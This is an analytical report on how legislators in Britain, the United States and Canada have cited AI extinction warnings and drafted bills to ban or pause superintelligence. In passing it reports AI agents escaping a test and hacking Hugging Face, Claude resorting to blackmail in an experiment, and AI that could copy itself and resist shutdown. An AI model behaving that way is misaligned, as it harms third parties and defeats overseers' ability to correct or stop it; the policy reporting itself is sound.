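The draft would require monitoring of computing power but allow people to use it. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's listed skills, such as filtering its training data. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. This ban addresses the intelligence explosion that Lord Strasburger described to peers in January, because it would forbid anyone from letting a system do the research needed to design its own successors.

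An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the destruction of the model and the equipment used to build it.

The home secretary would hold most of the powers. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its AI systems without the company watching. The home secretary could suspend work that risked contributing to a superintelligence and issue emergency directions lasting up to six months, even to a company that had broken no rules. Those directions could serve much of the kill switch's purpose and would also cover unreleased models.

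The government would also have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, though not to achieve one, since no British law can oblige other countries to sign a treaty. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year.

The draft includes neither the independent regulator nor the licences for developers that ControlAI had earlier said it wanted.

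### The warnings Sobel cited

When Sobel introduced the bill, he said AI company chiefs saw a 10% to 25% chance of the technology wiping out humanity, UnHerd (2026) reported. In January, Lord Fairfax had attributed the same range to Anthropic's chief executive alone.

The longer extracts in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* are about control and sovereignty. Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said it would be able to improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also said that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU.

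Sobel had written about the proposal beforehand in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He cited extinction warnings from Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives, and noted that OpenAI systems had broken out of a test and hacked another company that summer. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, who thought the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan".

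Irving's remark is the most useful of these to Sobel because it supports the bill's remedy as well as the fear behind it. The chief executives who signed the CAIS statement had not asked for a ban, but Irving, who had studied advanced models for the British government, favoured waiting. Even so, by saying "yet", Irving left room for building superintelligence later, and was describing a plan for the world, while most of Sobel's bill would apply only in Britain.

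### Objections to the bill

The draft would not criminalize activities carried out wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would probably be the most exposed of the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on in the United States, and any company could try to move the forbidden work there. Britain might then lose some of its AI industry and still face a superintelligence built elsewhere.

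Sobel conceded that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but thought it would force the government to confront the threat. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argued that Britain should act at home first because the AI Security Institute tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis and could not protect the country from a superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepted that a national ban would not be enough. He wrote that any ban in the United States should come with an international policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere, beginning with agreements between pairs of countries.

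These answers present the bill as a first move in a negotiation, so its value depends on whether other countries follow. A ban might make Britain a more credible advocate for a treaty, but neither Sobel nor Miotti explained why it would persuade the American or Chinese government.

A treaty would also need inspectors who could find the forbidden work. To detect it, the draft relies mainly on a record of who uses large amounts of computing power. That record would be little help if superintelligence is as easy to hide as Lord Markham argued in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026).

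The draft could also catch much ordinary research. Programmers want models that are better at finding flaws in software, but this may also make the models better at hacking. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably, but failing to take a precaution prescribed by the government would usually be enough.

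Miotti answers that the ban concerns superintelligence, not AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. The draft bill gives some protection to other work. Ministers would have to keep the burden on developers proportionate to the risk and explain to Parliament why each precaution was needed, and companies that reported accidents could receive lighter treatment. But ministers would write the precautions after the bill had passed, so MPs would be voting for a ban without knowing how much research it covered.

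The main prohibitions would apply to the government too, with no exemption for the armed forces or intelligence services. Sobel would presumably defend this by saying that a superintelligence "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield". That is a good answer if nobody can control a superintelligence, but it is much weaker for precursors such as automated hacking, which a military might be able to control and would certainly want if its enemies had it.

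The draft also contains some plain mistakes. The penalty for ignoring the government's precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which requires the minister to review a document, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence. A parliamentary lawyer could correct this quickly, but a criminal law must state exactly what it punishes.

### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

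Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, they included 15 former ministers, former civil service head Robin Butler and former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat, but the government didn't change its answer.

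On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broader AI law. In LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*, he asked for a single regulator with the power to enforce its rules, and for proportionate regulation aimed at the greatest risks. The committee wanted stricter duties for riskier systems and a ban on some uses of AI that violate human rights. Its proposal is much closer to Labour's manifesto promise than Sobel's own bill is, and ministers would find it harder to dismiss as extreme.

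Sobel had introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech to make the case for a new law. MPs often use it to draw attention to a subject. To go further, a bill needs a second reading, which is the first full debate and vote on its principles. The government controls most of the parliamentary time available for this.

The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, and MPs who won a place in a ballot go first. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, a single shout of "object" stops it from advancing that day. If they reach it, opponents can keep talking until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Sobel's letter had a little over 70 signatures, and some were from peers, who can't vote in the Commons.

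The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. The press does not appear to have reported any debate or vote on it that day, most likely because MPs never reached it. Reports of the plans that Burnham described to MPs on 30 November mention no ban on superintelligence.

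## How have members of the US Congress used the warnings since 2025?

At a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, several members asked about the risk of losing control of AI. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" people faced. She asked him whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a failure by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

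The hearing was mostly about beating China at AI. Tokuda's questions gave a reason to doubt that aim, because if nobody can control the AI, the country that builds it first is no safer than the country that loses the race.

Republicans were worried too, according to excerpts in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Neal Dunn of Florida brought up the experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that automate AI research. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

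The remedies came mainly from Democrats. Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI, and Ro Khanna asked about outside checks on safety standards. Raja Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He called this "just common sense". But nobody knows how to verify that a system is aligned with human values, so a strict regulator might never approve any AGI.

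That September, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House Oversight subcommittee that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build superintelligence and that their leaders were "deadly serious". The subcommittee, chaired by the Republican Nancy Mace, took his testimony as a reason to go faster, and headed its account of the hearing with a call for the United States to "Dominate the Tech Race" (EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*).

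Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had questioned Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell in 2023. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. It covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold as in Mitt Romney's 2024 framework. The unofficial summary on Congress Docket lists what would count as an "adverse AI incident", including a loss of control, scheming by an AI system, a risk that an adversary could turn it into a weapon, and a threat to critical infrastructure. In May 2023 Blumenthal had taken Altman's sentence about human survival to be about jobs, but the bill he sponsored in 2025 includes a legal definition of superintelligence.

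The two senators define "deploy" as giving anyone access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that ran a powerful model only in its own laboratory would not have deployed it. The bill could still cover such a model, because it treats a company as a developer once the company takes steps to start training.

### Sanders and his experts

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, gave a long speech on AI on 25 February 2026, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. He quoted company leaders at length, but mostly on jobs. Elon Musk had said AI and robots would "replace all jobs", and the head of Microsoft AI expected machines to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

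Sanders relied on Geoffrey Hinton when he discussed the survival of humanity. He said Hinton had told him there was "a real chance" that people could lose control to AI. He first said that "some very knowledgeable people" feared an existential threat, and later in the speech he told senators that he was deeply concerned about it himself.

He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, then announced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. He introduced it in the Senate on 25 March. The bill opens with findings that leading experts and company leaders had warned of "catastrophic consequences", according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). As evidence, it quotes Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon", and the line from Amodei about "almost unimaginable power"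 that Lord Hunt had cited in the House of Lords. It also quotes both men on job losses. A moratorium might well delay those losses, but it would do less about extinction, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

In June, Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since 1,000 experts signed a warning letter in 2023, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). He presumably meant the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Musk signed.

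By August, Sanders was quoting the companies' promises as well as their warnings. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sanders (2026) reminded them that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025. He also quoted scientists at the companies who had called for a way to pause development worldwide, and the head of the CIA, who had described AI models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

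Promises are useful to a legislator because a company can be held to a promise but not to a prediction. All three promises were conditional, though, and Sanders declared on his own authority that AI had reached the critical threshold. He told the three men that if they did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would.

### Coxon's resignation

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Their announcement, published by Sanders's office as *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, dwelt on an incident in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of a test, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the same day Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican,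 introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

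Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he added, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

Hubinger only partly supported Coxon's warning. Coxon described a danger that could arrive by 2030, but Hubinger's estimate covered the period to about 2036, so it did not confirm Coxon's date. The 10% figure was also Hubinger's own estimate rather than his company's.

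Neither man told Congress much that was new. Hinton had already put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Bengio and Russell had testified to senators three years earlier. But the warning was now harder to treat as hypothetical, because Hubinger still worked for the company whose product he feared and members had just learned that OpenAI's agents could break into another firm.

Most of the responses came on Wednesday 9 September, and Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes them:

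- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI.
- Khanna proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and supported "kill switches" for AI systems that behave dangerously.
- Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, wanted urgent talks with China about safety and testing.
- Hawley notified Altman that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman with questions about it.
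- Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, appeared on the television programme *The View* and said, "This is scary stuff."

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, also hoped to advance a bill that Klobuchar was writing. It would require developers to test their models with government experts, and was aimed at AI that could help people create nuclear or biological threats, which were among the dangers Romney's group had focused on in 2024.

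Members of Congress heard warnings that AI could kill everyone and responded mostly with proposals about hacking, weapons and diplomacy. According to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously", a remark that does not commit him to any particular law.

### Hinton's briefing

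On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a one-day conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The programme included Sanders, Casar, Blumenthal, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). In his speech, Sanders asked for a treaty with China, pointing out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s despite their opposing politics.

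Sanders hosted a private briefing for senators of both parties the next day. The speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. As in Britain, a campaign group helped bring experts and legislators together.

There is no public transcript, but the press reported parts of what Hinton said. According to NDTV Profit (2026), which relayed a report by NBC News, he said legislators had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He also said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, but many now expected it in a few.

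Speaking to reporters afterwards, Hinton said AI had begun "designing better AI" and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". The comparison suits an argument for regulation because Chernobyl frightened governments into action without ending the world. Hinton's one-year deadline is a guess about both technology and politics, and his own work could inform him only about the technology. The House had meanwhile adjourned for the November elections.

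That Wednesday, Casar used the warnings to argue that AI should have a federal agency, as nuclear weapons had. He told a conference held by the news organisation Politico that Altman and Amodei had signed "statements saying this could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons". He was probably thinking of the CAIS statement, which both men signed, but it compares AI with nuclear war as a priority and doesn't say the two are equally dangerous. Altman did propose a federal agency for AI to the Senate in 2023.

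### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said in a statement that the Orlando Advocate reposted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In February he had been more cautious, describing what some knowledgeable people feared. Casar attributed the warning to experts and named both "the wrong humans" and "rogue AI" as ways superintelligence might kill people.

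The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any AI system that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is no better than people at other things.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described this second test inconsistently. Their press release refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" it across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The summary's wording would also ban AGI, so it would apply much earlier and would forbid what the leading companies, including OpenAI, say they are trying to build.

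The bill would impose a pause on other powerful models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Hawley and Blumenthal had set theirs ten times higher. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

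The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The president would choose the department's head, so a president who opposed the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who favoured light rules.

Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). They would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

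Like Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, this bill covers precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, such as an AI's ability to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and change its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was also aimed at AI that builds better versions of itself.

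An individual who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Some offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could receive what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. The government would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad, using export controls among other tools.

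The bill drew support from a few people inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both supported the ban itself, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not done when they signed the CAIS statement.

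The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Republicans and Democrats

Members of both parties cite the same small group of scientists and companies, and they have made several proposals together. They differ mainly in what they would let the government stop.

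| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new data centres until Congress passes safeguards |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents |
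| Klobuchar's planned bill, September 2026 | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz (Republican) | Testing for nuclear and biological threats |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence, pause above 10²⁵ operations |

The proposals with Republican support call for tests or guidelines, while the two that would halt work come from the left. Kill switches fall in between. Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, Khanna endorsed the idea in September, and President Trump had also said he favoured kill switches.

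The left's proposals draw on an older dispute with the technology industry. Sanders treats the warnings as proof that a handful of "oligarchs" should not decide the future, and in June he introduced a bill to tax AI companies' stock and put the proceeds into a public fund. He might have wanted much of this programme even without the extinction warnings.

Some Republicans distrust AI companies as much as Sanders does. Hawley warned of their power in 2023, and Bannon, like Sanders, has campaigned against data centres. Other Republicans more readily accept warnings about hostile countries or terrorists. The threat of a hostile state with AI-designed weapons fits their existing view of national security, whereas a warning that an AI could escape an American laboratory implies that American companies need restraining.

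In the same week that Cruz called the danger scary and spoke in favor of a law on catastrophic risks, he shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes.

### The case against

The most common objection in Washington concerns China. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead. At the Politico event where Casar spoke, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, had dismissed the idea that China would hold back if America limited itself, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

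Casar answered that he wanted the pause to come with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", and he thought American rules would show Beijing that Washington was serious. He also said that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them too.

The first answer depends on China agreeing to inspections. The second is only half convincing, because Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy but could still advance on their own while American companies paused, and the gap would shrink. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

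Guthrie's objection, like Lord Markham's argument in the House of Lords, rests on the assumption that the winner of the AI race can control the AI it has built. Casar disputed this, comparing the race to a car speeding towards a cliff.

The White House also argues that regulation would harm innovation. Trump said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him promising to "only encourage superintelligence", which Casar treated as support for the technology that experts fear. But Trump had just ordered his officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, so he may have meant only that he would encourage AI.

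Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, though it includes measures on national security. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump also signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill want to replace this reliance on developers' consent.

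Casar's pause would hinder innovation, and his enthusiasm for "medical breakthroughs" shows that he recognises this. The pause would exempt any system trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which would protect much specialised work. But it would stop researchers from adapting the largest general models to new uses, perhaps for years.

Other critics doubt the warnings themselves. Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, and four days later he called talk of catastrophic risk a "HOAX". David Sacks, his AI adviser, joined Cruz in questioning Coxon's motives. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI policies, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Some suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, since it was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

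Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The groups that promote such warnings have ties to some of Anthropic's staff, which gives critics something to investigate, but a coordinated warning could still be correct. Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as marketing, because in it he told possible investors that his company did not know how to control what it was trying to build.

### After the November elections

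Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House since 2025, said the party's agenda "on day 1" should include a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an "out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence. These are the main provisions of Casar's bill, and she was one of its original sponsors.

Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence without citing anyone, three years after politicians began relying on scientists' authority on this subject. The only reason she gave in the post was the state of the industry, and she did not mention extinction.

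Ansari has some means of pursuing the subject through the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, to which the House sent Casar's bill. She sits on two of its subcommittees, including the one that heard Hammond's testimony in 2025. But she leads neither, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Before the elections, Democratic leaders in the House had discussed creating a select committee on AI, which would give the House a permanent place to consider the subject.

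Many communities voted on data centres the same day and most rejected them, but local opponents were worried about electricity bills and noise rather than extinction. Sanders later said that 46 of 47 such votes had gone against data centres, in a speech chiefly about the danger AI poses to humanity.

He gave that speech on the Senate floor on 2 December, having already made his case in essays for *In These Times* in September and *The Atlantic* in October. He called AI "a national emergency" and asked senators not to take his opinion on it. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. He used each expert for a separate point:

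- Hinton thought it conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Sanders also cited his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within a few decades.
- Bengio had said that people still didn't know how to make sure machines "won't turn against us".
- Hubinger had said that AI could kill all humans.
- Amodei had written in January that AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control".
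- Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years.

Only the first and third of these are about extinction. The others are about losing control of AI, which Sanders treated as the step before extinction. In February he had quoted company leaders largely on jobs, but in December he quoted Amodei and Musk on losing control.

He told senators that anyone who dismissed the experts as alarmists was asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the companies, including Musk and Altman. He had just cited Musk's own warning. Doing both is consistent if people are most believable when they admit something against their own interest, but it requires listeners to believe Musk about the danger and distrust him about almost everything else.

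Sanders said that the fears might be misplaced, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry." Lord Ravensdale used the same reasoning in 2023, taking it from Martin Weitzman. Unlike Ravensdale, Sanders cited an estimate of the risk, but he did not estimate how far a ban would reduce it.

The speech came after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The halt helped Sanders show that the concern was sincere, but it was voluntary and limited to one company. OpenAI has described raising its models' intelligence gradually as safety methods improve. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts this approach with the permanent limit that Sanders wants.

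Neither version of the bill has become law, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his. Even with Democrats in charge of both chambers, he would have to win over Trump or persuade two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

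## What has been said in Canada, the European Union and elsewhere?

On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture, read the CAIS statement to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was studying AI and its regulation. Their testimony is in the committee's official transcript, *Evidence* (2025). Both men disclosed ties to ControlAI, which Leahy advises and Alfour helped to found. Nine days later, Iqbal Mohamed read the same statement to MPs in Westminster Hall.

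British legislators mostly quoted the warnings themselves. In Canada the warnings reached Parliament largely through committee witnesses, whom MPs and senators could question.

### The ethics committee

Leahy began by noting that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He offered this as proof that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. But scientists had already measured the ozone hole, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases that caused it. The danger from superintelligence is still a prediction, and the companies trying to build it have no obvious substitute.

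After reading out the CAIS statement, Leahy told MPs that superintelligence was the source of the extinction risk, a link that isn't in the statement. He defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant mental tasks and is "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control". The last part makes his main claim, that nobody could control superintelligence, true by definition. The committee needed to know whether AI that far outperforms people must also escape their control. On that question, Leahy repeated that developers grow their models, and he thought Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand 3% of how the models work was somewhat too high.

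He wanted Canada to recognise superintelligence as a security threat that poses an extinction risk, start negotiating an international prohibition, and prevent anyone from developing it in the country. Five weeks later, Lord Fairfax, whom ControlAI had also helped, asked the British government for the same three things.

Two Conservatives, Gabriel Hardy and Michael Barrett, asked what would happen if Canada held back and other countries didn't. Alfour accepted that there was a real race to build AI that people can still control, and that whoever leads it stands to benefit. But he said that once somebody builds a superintelligence, every country loses, because none of them can control it.

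This answer is clear in theory but hard for a government to apply. Leahy told the same hearing that developers might not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late, so a country racing for the benefits wouldn't know when to stop. He and Alfour therefore wanted to regulate precursors, such as data centres and AI that automates AI research. Alfour admitted that these were "a moving target", because building a superintelligence gets easier as technology improves.

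Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked whether they wanted to halt the development of AI or its use, given that most of the systems Canadians use come from abroad. Leahy said he was concerned with development, and that he enjoyed many AI products. He said AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, while a superintelligence would probably be a computer file that spreads and that nobody can delete. Sari agreed about the danger but was not optimistic about an international agreement.

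Luc Thériault, of the separatist Bloc Québécois, raised a rival proposal from the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had told the committee the week before that a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI was not yet politically feasible. Thériault said the institute's head wanted countries to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a shutdown later. Leahy didn't know the proposal but saw value in stop buttons. An employee of a large technology company had once told him that the company couldn't shut down all its servers because nobody there knew where they all were. But Leahy thought governments that waited to see a superintelligence before acting would be too late.

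Some of the other questions followed party lines. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, pointed out that the government's existing AI strategy put commercialisation first and standards second. He quoted Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, who had promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Two Liberals, Linda Lapointe and Leslie Church, asked about the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which the government had launched in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. Lapointe told the witnesses she found their comments "very disturbing". Alfour said such institutes were important, but that governments already had enough worrying results and needed to act on them.

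### A second witness and the question of fear

On 26 January 2026 the committee heard Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), he warned that an AI smarter than people might see them as an obstacle to its goal, and that humanity might never regain control. He contrasted this with a nuclear meltdown, from which the world eventually recovers.

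Barrett asked for specific evidence and asked how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié mentioned scams, cyberattacks and chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide. He conceded that these harms did not in themselves justify a whole-of-government effort, but said they mattered because of where they were heading. For this he relied on company chief executives and former company engineers, who thought smarter-than-human AI was possible within two to five years.

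MPs could check the present harms in his answer, which are well documented but fall far short of extinction. They had to take the forecast of extinction on trust, and it comes from other people. Tessari L'Allié later described himself as a generalist who refers to experts. Barrett used his last few seconds to suggest that Canada might first have to deal with harms such as deepfakes. Another Conservative, Michael Cooper, then asked about teenagers and chatbots.

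Tessari L'Allié had recommended strengthening Canada's defences against cyberattacks and drones, and Thériault asked whether that was a losing strategy if AI kept getting more powerful. Tessari L'Allié agreed that in the long term only an international solution would work. He wanted Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. This proposal is more modest than Leahy's request for a prohibition, and perhaps more realistic, but it would be useless if the crisis were irreversible.

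In December, Thériault complained that Solomon did not want to meet the committee, but the minister appeared on 5 February, as the committee's *Evidence* for that day shows. According to the committee's chair, by late April other priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" were keeping MPs from the subject (The Wire Report, *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee*, 2026).

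### Four more committees

At least four Canadian committees besides the ethics committee studied AI in 2026. ControlAI reports that it testified to the ethics committee and three of these. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, which is not on ControlAI's list, heard Geoffrey Hinton on 26 February, according to its transcript (2026).

Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, said that the House industry committee held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn. The Senate's human rights committee has already reported. The summary of the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* focuses on jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination. The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications was still holding hearings in April, according to its *Evidence* (2026).

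| Committee | Subject | Witnesses who warn of extinction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ethics | AI and its regulation | Leahy, Alfour, Tessari L'Allié, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Delayed, April 2026 |
| House industry | AI in Canadian industry | ControlAI | Hearings ended June 2026 |
| Senate social affairs | AI's impact on Canada | Hinton | Interim report, June 2026 |
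| Senate human rights | Human rights and economic security | ControlAI | Report published |
| Senate transport and communications | AI in information and communication technology | ControlAI | Hearings in April 2026 |

That April, one witness told a Senate committee that the government must ban superintelligence to prevent human extinction and the erosion of democracy, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

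After hearing such testimony, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology issued an interim report that defined superintelligence as the "hypothetical zenith of AI capacity" and listed emergency planning against its threat among the priorities for a later phase of the study. Neither the report's executive summary nor its recommendations mention extinction. The committee attributed Canadians' unease partly to a normal reaction to unfamiliar technology, and hoped to hear more about AI's benefits next.

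Its recommendation on regulation was much firmer. The senators wanted the government to "urgently" create a legal framework guided by the precautionary principle, which means taking precautions before the evidence of harm is complete. Developers would have to test risky systems before deploying them, and an independent regulator would enforce the rules. The senators did not judge the fears of extinction, which Baroness Stowell's committee had dismissed while recommending similar tests. The senators have until 31 December 2026 to submit their final report.

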